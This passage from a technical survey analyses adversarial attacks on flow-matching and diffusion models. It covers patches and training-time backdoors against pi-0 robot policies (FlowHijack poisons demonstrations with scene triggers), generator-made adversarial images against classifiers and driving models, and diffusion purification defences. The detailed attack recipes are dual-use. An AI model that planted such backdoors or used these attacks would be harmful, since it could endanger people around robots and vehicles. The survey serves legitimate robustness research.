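On pi-0, attacking several early steps was less effective than attacking only the first, contrary to what one would expect. The attack on the first step alone had an average success rate of 99.8%. Summing $J_t$ over the first three steps lowered the rate to 77.5%, and summing over the first five gave 79.7%.

*DRIFT* attributes this to conflicting gradients. Each step has its own gradient with respect to the patch, and a colour change that disturbs one step may help another. The gradients for the first and last steps have a cosine similarity of about −0.35. Two gradients of length 1 at that angle sum to a vector of length 1.14 instead of 2, so 43% of their combined length cancels. Over all ten steps, 55% of the combined length cancels.

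To test this explanation, the attacker can use PCGrad, a method that removes from each gradient the part that opposes another gradient. It changed the results as follows:

| Steps attacked | Gradient length kept | Success with a plain sum | Success with PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 94% | 92% | 100% |
| First 5 | 88% | 77% | 100% |
| All 10 | 45% | 14.9% | 30.9% |

PCGrad helped every time, so the gradient conflict is probably real, but it is less clear that it explains all of the attack's loss of strength. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so cancellation hurts the attack only where it reverses a sign, not where it merely shrinks an entry, and with three steps there is little cancellation. The three-step results were also unstable, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points on one suite. With all ten steps, the attack remained weak even after PCGrad, perhaps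 because conflicts remained or because gradients through a long path are hard to use.

Patches optimised for any one of the first six steps broke nearly all tasks, while patches for any of the last four had almost no effect. The experiments therefore don't show that the first step is the most vulnerable. *DRIFT* targets it because attacking it takes the least compute and leaves the most steps for an error to grow.

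Each finished patch is visible to the policy during all ten steps, whichever step it was optimised for. The failure of the late-step patches therefore shows that late velocities are a poor guide for designing a patch, not that the late steps are robust to a good one. Late in sampling, the half-finished action chunk already contains most of the information the network needs, so the picture probably has less direct influence on the velocity. Optimising a patch to act through the earlier steps as well requires a gradient that runs back through all of them.

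In a more direct test, the policy received the patched picture during only one step and the clean picture during the rest. When the patch appeared at an early step, the disturbance first shrank and then grew about threefold. The immediate disturbance was largest when the patch appeared at the third or fourth step, but it didn't grow further. The experiment measured changes in velocity, so we can't tell from it how many tasks would fail if an attacker could interfere with just one step.

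### A backdoor in the early part of the path

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks pi-0 during training. The attacker fine-tunes the public model to add a backdoor, then publishes it as an improved version. The trigger is part of the scene, such as an upside-down cup or a plant in the background, unlike the prompt and noise triggers in the previous section.

For a triggered observation $o'$, the attacker chooses a harmful action chunk $A^*$ and trains the network to minimise

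$$\mathbb{E}_{t \le t_0}\,\big\|v_\theta(A_t, t, o') - (A^* - e)\big\|^2, \qquad A_t = (1-t)e + tA^*$$

This is ordinary flow matching towards the wrong action, restricted to times up to $t_0$. $A^*$ can be a fixed pose that paralyses the robot, or the correct action plus a small constant offset that makes the robot miss its target. The model also trains on clean examples as usual. A third loss term keeps the length of the velocity vector close to normal. Without it, the arm moved in bursts at about three times its usual top speed. Five of the 50 demonstrations for each task carry the trigger.

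The table shows attack success with the small offset. BadVLA is a backdoor for token-based policies, which An and colleagues adapted to pi-0.

| Trigger | Attack | Long | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of an object | BadVLA | 62.2% | 11.2% | 68.9% | 13.4% |
| State of an object | FlowHijack | 64.4% | 100% | 73.1% | 91.1% |
| Background | BadVLA | 67.1% | 11.7% | 71.1% | 15.3% |
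| Background | FlowHijack | 88.9% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

Without the trigger, the success rate fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. On the Goal suite, an upside-down cup activated the backdoor even at half or twice its original size, but an upright or fallen cup made only about 10% of tasks fail. BadVLA did work well when the trigger was a conspicuous white patch, with an attack success rate of 95% to 100%. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor in pi-0 without attacking the velocity field, though attacking it helps with subtle triggers.

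Unlike DRIFT, FlowHijack needs a fairly wide range of early times. On Goal, attack success was 23.9% with $t_0=0.1$, 57.4% with $t_0=0.2$, and 100% with $t_0=0.4$ or more. The two results are compatible because DRIFT only has to find one picture that misleads a trained network, while FlowHijack has to train the network to respond in a new way. An and colleagues argue that a narrow range of times gives too little training signal for this.

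They also say that the sampler amplifies a small early error into a large final one, while the later part of the field stays mostly intact. That can't be true in general. Suppose the observation allows only one correct action chunk $A$. The exact field is then

$$v(x,t) = \frac{A-x}{1-t}$$

and it leads to $A$ from any point $x$. An attacker who controls the path until $t=0.4$ and then lets this field take over achieves nothing. An early push can have a lasting effect if there are several plausible actions and the push moves the sample towards a different one.

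For a small constant offset, another explanation seems more likely. The network may carry the malicious response over to later times, because the trigger remains visible after $t_0$ and no loss term trains the network on the correct late direction for triggered scenes. The success rates can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, but measurements of the late velocities with and without the trigger could be.

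### Fresh changes to every camera picture

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, study a much fainter change that covers the whole picture. Their attack, TPCA, computes a new perturbation with 40 PGD updates every time the robot takes new pictures. In simplified form, it maximises

$$\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\|a'_j - a_j\| \;+\; w\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|v'_k - v_k\|$$

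Primes mark values under attack. The first sum is the change in the five commands that the robot will carry out before it takes its next observation. The second sum is the change in velocity over all $K=5$ sampling steps, weighted by $w$, which is between 0.24 and 0.6 and rises as the commands move further from their clean values.

Pan and colleagues compare this with an endpoint attack that sets $w=0$ and is otherwise identical. "Drop" is the fall in pi-0.5's task success, in percentage points, and "shift" is the distance between the attacked and clean commands:

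| Budget | TPCA: drop | Endpoint: drop | TPCA: shift | Endpoint: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 98 | 98 | 1.91 | 1.41 |
| 2/255 | 91 | 87 | 1.43 | 0.94 |
| 1/255 | 38 | 17 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

Random noise within the largest budget had no effect on task success. The endpoint attack made nearly every trial fail at 3/255, including against pi-0.5, the model that needed the larger patch in *DRIFT*. This is evidence against the idea that only attacks on the sampling path can defeat flow-matching policies. An attacker who can adjust every pixel for each new scene has a much easier task than one who needs a single small patch that works in all scenes.

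In these results, information about the path helps most when the perturbation budget is small. They come from one LIBERO task, though, and both attacks were weaker on two others. At 2/255, TPCA lowered success on those two tasks by 35 and 47 points, compared with 22 and 43 for the endpoint attack. At 1/255, TPCA lowered it by only 2 and 5 points, and the endpoint attack had no effect. The endpoint attack also uses some information about the path, because two smaller terms that both versions share depend on the velocities or the shape of the path.

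TPCA gains from using all five steps, while DRIFT weakens as it uses more steps, except for a small rise from three to five. Pan and colleagues didn't test a version that uses only the first step, so the experiments don't directly contradict each other. TPCA also adds the velocities to a loss that already targets the commands, and fits its perturbation to one scene at a time. The advice to attack only the first step may therefore apply to universal patches but not to flow-matching policies in general.

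### Defences

*DRIFT* tests JPEG compression of the camera picture as a defense, which requires no training. At a quality setting of 50 or lower, attack success fell to between 0% and 12% on three suites, but it remained between 16% and 21% on Long, the suite with the longest tasks. An attacker who included the compression in the PGD updates raised success from 2% to 28.7% at quality 50. Compression makes the attack harder, but 28.7% is still a high failure rate for a robot.

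Backdoors were harder to remove. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, the fixed-pose version of FlowHijack still succeeded in 67.7% of trials on Goal and 55.6% on Spatial. An and colleagues also tried rejecting movements that end more than 10 cm from the target. This cut the fixed-pose version's success rate from 100% to 17.8%, but the small-offset version still succeeded 82.2% of the time. Such a filter also needs the target's location, which a real robot often gets only from the policy being checked.

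Guo, Wu and colleagues retrained pi-0 on worst-case errors in the commands and on disturbed images and instructions. During training, they also used PGD to change the images by up to 8/255. Average success under their 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without disturbances barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.5%. Success improved most when the images were disturbed. With 10% dead pixels, for example, it rose from 20.8% to 93.8%.

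They didn't test the retrained model against an optimised patch. An attack like TPCA would be an obvious test, because the model's training budget is larger than any that TPCA used. However, the training used three PGD updates, far fewer than TPCA's 40, and DRIFT's patch can change its pixels by much more than 8/255.

There is some evidence from a real robot that retraining helps. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a printed patch lowered a PiPER robot arm's average success rate on three tasks from 72.0% to 23.0%. Fine-tuning the policy to withstand such patches raised it to 65.0%. The test used the same patch before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well the fine-tuned policy would withstand a patch designed against it.

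### From the simulator to a real robot

The DRIFT experiments pasted the patch digitally into simulated pictures, always at the same pixels. A printed sticker would look different depending on the lighting, the printer's colours and the camera's focus. A wrist camera helps the attacker because it moves with the gripper, which keeps the sticker in roughly the same place in the picture. But compression stopped most of the original attack, which suggests the patch relies on fine detail that printing could also destroy.

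Printed patches can make other robot policies fail. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports tests with an 18 cm patch in front of a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. An and colleagues also tested FlowHijack on a real Franka arm controlled by pi-0. In one case, a white bag in the background made the gripper miss an ink bottle. They say the backdoored models fail consistently when the trigger is present, but they support this with case studies instead of success rates.

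A TPCA attacker must intercept the camera feed and compute a new perturbation before each set of five commands, which takes roughly 200 forward and 200 backward passes through the velocity network. Someone with that much control over the robot's computer might be able to change the motor commands directly. TPCA is therefore more useful for measuring the policy's worst-case sensitivity than for attacking robots in practice.

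Attackers without the exact weights would have to transfer a patch from another model. DRIFT's patches transferred poorly. A 64-pixel patch made for pi-0 succeeded in 8.9% of cases on pi-0.5, and one made for pi-0.5 succeeded in 24.7% on pi-0. Owners often fine-tune a public model for their own robot, so an attacker may have only the original model's weights. Patches may transfer better in that case, because a fine-tuned copy probably resembles its original more than pi-0 resembles pi-0.5.

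Newer work suggests that poor transfer may be a weakness of DRIFT rather than a general protection. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) optimises a patch against the last hidden layer of the network that generates the actions, and claims strong black-box transfer across five robot policies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attacker who doesn't need the policy's weights and optimises a patch by submitting images to the policy and observing the actions it predicts.

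DRIFT, FlowHijack and TPCA all target pi-0 or pi-0.5, so they provide little evidence about flow-matching policies with other designs. They also don't show whether flow matching makes a robot easier or harder to attack than token prediction does. Pi-0 did slightly better than the token-predicting pi-0-FAST under random disturbances, and optimised patches can defeat both pi-0 and OpenVLA, which also predicts tokens. A fair test would attack pi-0 and pi-0-FAST with patches of the same size, optimised with equal effort and the best objective for each model.

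## Can a generator be steered into making inputs that fool other models?

An attacker can also use a generator to fool another model. For example, they can steer the sampling so that the output looks like an ordinary photograph of a dog, but a classifier labels it as something else.

The older way to fool a classifier is to add noise to an existing photograph with projected gradient descent (PGD), keeping each pixel change small, for example within 8/255 of the pixel range, so that people still recognise the subject. A steered generator can change colours, textures and shapes well beyond that limit and still produce a natural-looking image that fools the classifier. Researchers call these images unrestricted adversarial examples.

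Without a budget, though, the correct label may change. If the steering turns the dog halfway into a cat, a classifier that labels the image "cat" may be right. FID can't detect this because it doesn't measure whether an image matches its intended content.

### Earlier attacks with diffusion models

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers. It sorts the attacks into those that change a latent, those that guide the sampling, those that design patches or physical objects, and those that try to get past purification (cleaning the classifier's input with a generative model).

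DiffAttack inverts a photograph to a noisy latent, adjusts the latent with a classifier's gradients, and regenerates the picture from it. An extra loss term helps preserve the picture's structure.

AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser steer a diffusion model toward adversarial images during sampling. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2024) argue that adding PGD gradients directly to the sampling steps produces unrealistic images, so AdvDiff uses separate guidance terms derived from the classifier. AdvDiffuser changes the predicted clean image at every step but protects its most important regions.

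These attacks need gradients from a classifier. If the victim's gradients are unavailable, the attacker can use a surrogate, another classifier trained for the same task, and hope the pictures also fool the victim.

### AdvFM: from a picture change to a velocity change

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *AdvFM* (2026), apply an idea similar to AdvDiffuser's to flow matching. The attack starts from a photograph mixed with noise. At time $t$, it estimates the finished picture by following the current velocity in a straight line for the remaining time:

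$$\hat x_t = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

PGD then finds a small change $d$ to this estimate that raises the surrogate's loss. To move the endpoint by $d$ in the remaining time $1-t$, the sample needs the extra velocity

$$\frac{d}{1-t}$$

This is $2d$ at $t=0.5$ and $10d$ at $t=0.9$. But the sampler follows the new velocity for only one step of length $h$, so the state moves by $hd/(1-t)$. With $h=0.05$, that is $0.1d$ at $t=0.5$ and $0.5d$ at $t=0.9$. The attack then makes a new estimate and repeats the procedure.

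*AdvFM* claims that a velocity change raises the victim's loss more than a comparable diffusion step does. Its proof assumes the ratio of step size to remaining time, $h/(1-t)$, exceeds 1 late in sampling. But a sampler that stops at $t=1$ never takes a step longer than the remaining time, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Another proof in the paper assumes the ratio is below 1.

On the last step, $h=1-t$, and the finished picture is

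$$x_t + (1-t)\Big(v_\theta(x_t,t) + \frac{d}{1-t}\Big) = \hat x_t + d$$

The last step of AdvFM just adds PGD noise to a finished picture. Only the pushes at earlier steps can become part of the picture's content, because the network processes them further. One could measure how much the flow contributes by comparing AdvFM with PGD applied only to the finished picture, at the same amount of visible change.

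The lookahead step deals with a timing problem. PGD chooses $d$ for the current estimate, but the next step starts from a different state, where the network may partly undo the push. AdvFM therefore maximises a mixture of the loss now and the loss after the next step:

$$w\,J(\hat x_t + d) + (1-w)\,J\big(\hat x_{t+h}(d)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the surrogate's loss. *AdvFM* treats the next estimate as moving by the same amount as the state, so the gradient of the second term is multiplied by $h/(1-t)$. Lookahead therefore matters mostly towards the end of sampling. With $w=0.3$ and $h=0.05$, the weight of the next gradient rises from 0.07 at $t=0.5$ to 0.35 at $t=0.9$, while the weight of the current gradient stays at 0.3.

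### How well AdvFM transfers

The table shows average attack success rates on seven classifiers that the attacker didn't use to make the pictures. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, and the CelebA classifiers recognise attributes of faces. "Best other" is the best of five earlier attacks, four of which use diffusion.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10: AdvFM | CIFAR-10: best other | CelebA: AdvFM | CelebA: best other |
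|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 59.8% | 51.8% | 60.9% | 52.3% |
| ResNet34 | 57.5% | 44.1% | 73.6% | 49.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.7% | 44.5% | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Swin-S | 49.6% | 44.7% | 60.2% | 52.7% |

AdvFM has the best average for every surrogate, but it isn't the best for every pair of models. For example, with VGG16 as the surrogate, AdvFM's CelebA pictures fooled ResNet34 45.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for DiffAttack's.

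An online summary of *AdvFM* also gives results for ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, transfer success was 72.1% with lookahead and 64.3% without it, compared with 64.4% for APA, an earlier diffusion attack. If these second-hand figures are correct, pushing the velocity without lookahead gave no advantage over APA in this test.

The adversarial images closely resemble the originals. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet34, the reported signal-to-noise ratio implies a typical pixel change of about 3.4/255, no larger than that of an ordinary PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. AdvAD, a diffusion-based attack, did slightly better on LPIPS (0.0013 against 0.0019) and structural similarity.

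AdvFM also fooled four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in 85.5% to 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.4% to 61.7% for the best earlier attack on each. These were white-box attacks, so the results don't measure transfer to other models. The published image-quality scores come from attacks on an undefended classifier. AdvFM's changes can add up over many steps, so the images that fooled the defended models may have been altered more. An attack that exceeds the budget used in adversarial training shows a real limit of the defence, but doesn't show that the defence fails within that budget.

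A generator may not be necessary for attacks like this. *DASH* (Nafi, 2026) combines only attacks with ordinary pixel budgets and tests the combination on adversarially trained models. It had higher success rates than AdvAD, by 20.63% in one comparison, and better image quality. We can't infer from these results how DASH would compare with AdvFM.

### Dual-Flow: one velocity field for many pictures

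AdvFM must run PGD again for every image. *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a velocity field that can be reused on new images without a classifier. The network is conditioned on the target class, so a single network can target many classes.

The attack has three stages:

1. Stable Diffusion's ordinary velocity field carries the photograph a quarter of the way back towards noise, from $t=1$ to $t=0.75$, in six steps.
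2. A second velocity field carries it forward again. This field comes from the same model with a small LoRA module added.
3. The attack clips the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than 16/255.

Training adjusts only the second field. Each step estimates the finished picture, clips it to the budget, and updates the LoRA so that a surrogate classifier assigns the picture to the target class. The next step starts from the state the field just produced, so the field trains on its own sampling path, as the student in *FlowErase-OPD* does.

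Dual-Flow is a targeted attack, so it must make the attacked model predict one chosen wrong label. The table shows success rates averaged over eight target classes. CGNC is an earlier generator that can handle many targets, and SU optimises each picture separately.

| Surrogate | Attack | Surrogate itself | Six unseen classifiers | Six robust classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | SU | 99.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
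| Inception-v3 | CGNC | 96.0% | 52.8% | 28.6% |
| Inception-v3 | Dual-Flow | 90.1% | 74.0% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-152 | SU | 95.1% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-152 | CGNC | 95.9% | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-152 | Dual-Flow | 92.4% | 70.8% | 66.9% |

SU fools its surrogate almost every time but hardly affects other classifiers, probably because it exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. Dual-Flow fools the surrogate slightly less often than SU does, but it fools other classifiers far more often.

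Only two of the six "robust" classifiers were trained on adversarial examples; the other four were trained on stylised or heavily altered images. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow still succeeded in about 55% of cases on each of the two adversarially trained models. It also succeeded in 53.0% of cases on DenseNet-121 after Gaussian smoothing of the input, compared with 28.3% for CGNC.

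The final clipping keeps these pictures within a pixel budget, so they are not unrestricted adversarial examples. Before clipping, the generator keeps the photograph's layout and colours but moves its content towards the target class. Chen, Sun and colleagues observe that features of that class remain visible in the perturbation after clipping. This may explain why the pictures transfer well, since different classifiers have learned to recognise the same features. A budget of 16/255 is also fairly large, and a person looking closely might notice the change.

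### Adversarial Flow Matching for driving models

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that turns noise into data in one step. The generator predicts the average velocity $u$ over the whole path instead of the velocity at one moment.

Their attack, AFM, encodes a camera picture as a latent and runs the generator backwards to a noise array $z$. It then adds one change to the noise and another to the average velocity:

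$$z_{\text{adv}} = (z+\delta_z) + u(z+\delta_z) + \delta_u$$

Each entry of $\delta_z$ and $\delta_u$ can change by at most 0.03. Only $\delta_z$ passes through the generator. Since the single step has length 1, $\delta_u$ is added directly to the finished latent, so "perturbing the velocity field" here amounts to adding noise to the latent just before decoding.

The attacker adjusts the two changes over fifty gradient updates to move the features in the victim's vision network as far as possible, with extra weight on the road and the areas that receive the most attention. This requires gradients from the vision network but not from the route planner.

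The attacked models were TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar data, and SimLingo, a vision-language-action model for driving. An attack succeeds if it makes the vehicle collide, leave the road or stray far from its lane. PerC-AL hides its changes in colours that human eyes are less sensitive to.

| Attack | TransFuser, ordinary traffic: success | LPIPS | SimLingo, daytime: success | LPIPS |
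|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 92.0% | 0.359 | 95.5% | 0.346 |
| PerC-AL | 97.1% | 0.694 | 71.4% | 0.089 |
| DiffAttack | 60.1% | 0.165 | 60.0% | 0.110 |
| AFM | 88.2% | 0.141 | 87.1% | 0.074 |

AFM comes close to PGD's success rate with a much less visible change. A smaller PGD budget would also make its change less visible, so a fairer comparison would adjust the budgets to give both attacks the same LPIPS.

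Zeng and colleagues used AFM to attack one frame in ten while SimLingo drove ten routes in a driving simulator. The average share of a route completed fell from 100% to 17.3%. PGD lowered it to 23.1%, and NCF, an attack that changes colours, lowered it to zero because the car never moved. AFM more often made the car leave the road, which is more dangerous than standing still. But each AFM image takes about 6.7 seconds to compute, so an attacker couldn't do this live on a moving car.

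Zeng and colleagues' transfer results don't support their conclusion that an attacker only needs to know that the victim contains a transformer. Pictures made for SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser in just 12.8% of cases. In the other direction, AFM succeeded in 46.7% of cases, but all six attacks scored between 45.0% and 50.7%, with PGD highest. Such similar results from such different methods suggest that SimLingo may fail on many of these pictures for some other reason. A test with random noise would help settle this. None of these driving models had a defence against adversarial pictures.

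### Querying the victim directly

An attacker who can send images to the victim model doesn't need a surrogate. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, use only the probabilities that the victim returns. One version of their attack nudges the latent in a random direction and in the opposite direction, decodes both results, and checks which image raises the probability of a wrong class. It averages the results over many directions to estimate the gradient.

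With 720 queries per picture, the attack lowered the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6. The best surrogate-based attack lowered it to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0. The gap is modest, given that the surrogate-based attack got no feedback from the victim model.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues also tried guiding the sampler towards the victim model's second most likely class. This lowered accuracy further, by 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, but strong guidance can add real features of that class to the picture, so some of the "errors" could be correct answers. Searching for a small change to the original prompt's embedding avoided most of the loss in image quality. With 60 queries per sampling step, this search lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7.

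The attack in *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang, 2026) uses even less information. It edits a picture using only one bit of feedback per attempt, so hiding a classifier's probabilities doesn't fully protect it.

### Who controls the generator?

High success rates in these experiments mainly show weaknesses in the models being fooled. They are much less evidence that generators are easy to hijack, because the attacker already controls the generator and can change its states, velocities or weights. Any sampler produces a different picture if someone adds a perturbation at the last step. A user who can only type prompts into a hosted service can't make these changes.

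Dual-Flow gives somewhat better evidence about control, since a small LoRA was enough to redirect a general image generator towards many target classes. Control also depended on the sampler. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the deterministic version succeeded on 70.8% of attempts against unseen classifiers, while the best version trained with fresh noise reached 46.0%. The lower rate with fresh noise doesn't protect the victim, because the attacker chooses the sampler.

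According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beerens and colleagues showed that poisoned training data can make a diffusion model produce adversarial images without guidance during sampling. Someone who downloaded such a model could produce these images unknowingly, and inspecting the sampling code would not reveal the cause.

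## How much adversarial noise does a diffusion or flow model remove?

A generator can also defend a classifier by cleaning each picture before it is classified. This method, called purification, works with an existing classifier and doesn't assume any particular attack.

### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure:

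1. Mix the incoming picture with a limited amount of noise.
2. Let a pre-trained diffusion model remove the noise with a stochastic sampler, starting from this mixture instead of pure noise.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

If the attacker has added a change $d$ to a clean picture $x$, the mixture is

$$\sqrt{a}\,(x+d) + \sqrt{1-a}\;e$$

where $a$ is the signal share, the square of the weight $a_t$ from the first section. Nie and colleagues prove that more noise always brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones. But noise also erases the content that determines the label, so the purifier has to stop early. With the standard noise schedule, their setting for CIFAR-10 corresponds to $a \approx 0.9$.

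DiffPure was tested on 512 pictures per dataset with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy (the share of attacked pictures that the classifier still labels correctly) was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable adversarially trained classifier. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, the figures were 40.93% and 37.89%. Against an attack that bends the picture slightly, DiffPure reached 55.0%, while a classifier trained only on pixel changes reached 4.8%.

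### How much does the noise hide?

For a single picture, we can calculate how well the noise alone hides the attack. The noisy versions of $x$ and $x+d$ follow two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$\frac{a\,\|d\|^2}{2(1-a)}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. Diffusion models usually scale these values to the range −1 to 1, which turns a change of 8/255 into 16/255. If the attacker changes every value by this much, $\|d\|^2 \approx 12.1$. The divergence is then about 54 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at $a=0.9$ and about 6 nats at $a=0.5$.

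Both values are large. Someone who knew the two pictures could tell which one a noisy mixture came from almost every time at $a=0.9$, and about 96% of the time at $a=0.5$. The noise alone would guarantee that the attack changes the probability of any label by at most 5 percentage points only if $a$ fell to about 0.001, which leaves almost nothing of the picture.

Larger images make this worse because the attacker can change more values. For a $256 \times 256$ image with half the budget, the divergence is about 360 nats at DiffPure's ImageNet setting.

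This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only shows that the divergence falls as the noise increases. It also concerns whole distributions, which can be closer together than individual pairs of pictures. But moderate noise clearly doesn't hide the adversarial change by itself, so the denoiser must help remove it.

### What the denoiser removes

Suppose that natural pictures follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ along some direction. If we keep the random draws fixed, noising followed by a perfect stochastic sampler passes on this fraction of a change in that direction:

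$$\frac{a\sigma^2}{a\sigma^2 + 1 - a}$$

| Spread of natural pictures | Passed on at $a=0.9$ | Passed on at $a=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 1$ | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first row could represent overall brightness, which varies a lot between photographs, and the second could represent fine pixel noise, which varies little. At $a=0.9$, the purifier removes 92% of a change in the second direction but only 10% of a change in the first. More noise removes more of the attack but also erases half of what distinguishes one picture from another. Nie and colleagues saw this trade-off in their tests, where adding noise steadily lowered accuracy on clean pictures, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

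The example also suggests that an attack can get past a purifier by making changes that resemble natural variation. *TARO* (2026) tested DiffBreak, an attack that uses low-frequency changes, on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy fell to 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser. The test used only 64 pictures. The result also isn't comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack limits the visible difference instead of the change per pixel.

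A deterministic sampler lets through the square root of the fraction above, which is 0.29 instead of 0.08 for fine noise at $a=0.9$. This may partly explain why DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when Nie and colleagues made the sampler deterministic. They suggest the deterministic version was weaker because it had less randomness to hinder the attack.

### Attacks that account for the purifier

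Nie and colleagues attacked the whole system using the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to get the gradient instead of storing every denoising step. Other tests used BPDA, which replaces the purifier with a simple approximation when computing gradients.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that both methods make purifiers look stronger than they are. Their own attack removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, so that ordinary gradients fit in memory. It runs 200 PGD updates and averages each gradient over 20 random draws, which is the expectation over transformation (EOT) from the fifth section. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

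| Purifier | Earlier attack | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | PGD with adjoint gradients | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |

GDMP guides the denoising towards the input image, which may restore the adversarial noise along with the content. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with averaging, and left DiffPure with 63.6% robust accuracy even when it used the better gradients.

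*ADBM* (2024) avoids the shortened sampler by recalculating intermediate values instead of storing them. Its estimate for DiffPure was 45.8%, so shortening the sampler probably made little difference.

*DiffAttack* (2023), unrelated to the photo-editing attack of the same name, adds a loss that disrupts the reconstruction at intermediate steps. Applying this loss at all steps worked better than applying it at only the first or last steps, unlike with DRIFT's patch for robots.

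Some newer tests still attack only the classifier. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), a purifier raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 65.6%, but the attack didn't target the purifier. Such a test is weak evidence of how well a defence would work against attackers who can study it. It is more relevant to removing protective noise from artwork, where the artist can't adapt the noise to the purifier.

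### Compression and randomness

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, investigated why any robustness remains. They first found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, increasing the distance from 1.08 to 3.64.

Most of this movement comes from the sampler's random draws. Liu and Wei purified slightly different versions of one picture, which started at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre. When the random draws varied, the average distance afterwards was 3.28. When every version had the same draws, it was 0.24. With the same draws, the purifier therefore moves all the versions to a new place but brings them closer together.

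Compression and randomness can both make an attack fail. To separate them, Liu and Wei used the same random draws during the attack and the test, so the attacker knew exactly which function to fool:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Draws unknown | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Draws unknown, gradients averaged | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Draws known | 23.7% | 29.5% |

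The CIFAR-10 attacks used PGD through the purifier. The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, so 29.5% is probably too high. Liu and Wei also cite another study that fixed the randomness and found only 16.8% for DiffPure.

Attacks optimised for different sets of draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging the gradients raised the correlation with the best attack for a given set to 0.17. Averaging is meant to find one change that works reasonably well for many draws, but each set has its own most damaging direction.

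Liu and Wei treat the accuracy with known draws as genuine robustness. This is the right measure if the attacker can predict or control the random numbers, as in DiffusionHijack. A service that keeps its random numbers secret gets some real protection against a single attempt. But attackers who can submit the same picture repeatedly get new draws each time and may need to succeed only once.

To measure compression, Liu and Wei keep the draws fixed and calculate

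$$\frac{\|f(x+d)-f(x)\|}{\|d\|}$$

for small random changes $d$, where $f$ is the purifier. The average for DiffPure's sampler on CIFAR-10 was 0.231, so a change of 8/255 reaches the classifier at roughly the strength of a change of 1.8/255. From this number and the size of the change needed to fool the classifier alone, Liu and Wei predicted a robust accuracy of 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%.

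The deterministic DDIM sampler compressed less, with a rate of 0.281. Its predicted robust accuracy was 10.6%, and the measured value was 10.9%. A version that denoised without adding noise first compressed the most, with a rate of 0.195, and had the highest robust accuracy, at 34.9%. This is good evidence that the denoiser causes most of the compression. Adding the same noise to two pictures reduces the difference between them by only 5% to 10%.

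The prediction of 40.9% was too high for that denoising-only version. One likely reason is that the compression rate is based on random changes, while an attacker can look for changes that the purifier shrinks less.

### Using much stronger noise

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) uses much more noise than DiffPure. In its ablation, robustness was highest when the noise had a standard deviation of 16, which corresponds to a signal share of about 0.004. At that noise level, the divergence in the CIFAR-10 example is only about 0.02 nats, so the noise hides the attack almost completely, but it also hides the picture.

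NADD therefore mixes the incoming picture back in during the early denoising steps. If $y$ is the state that ordinary denoising would reach next, the sampler moves to

$$(1-w)\,y + w\,(x+d+u)$$

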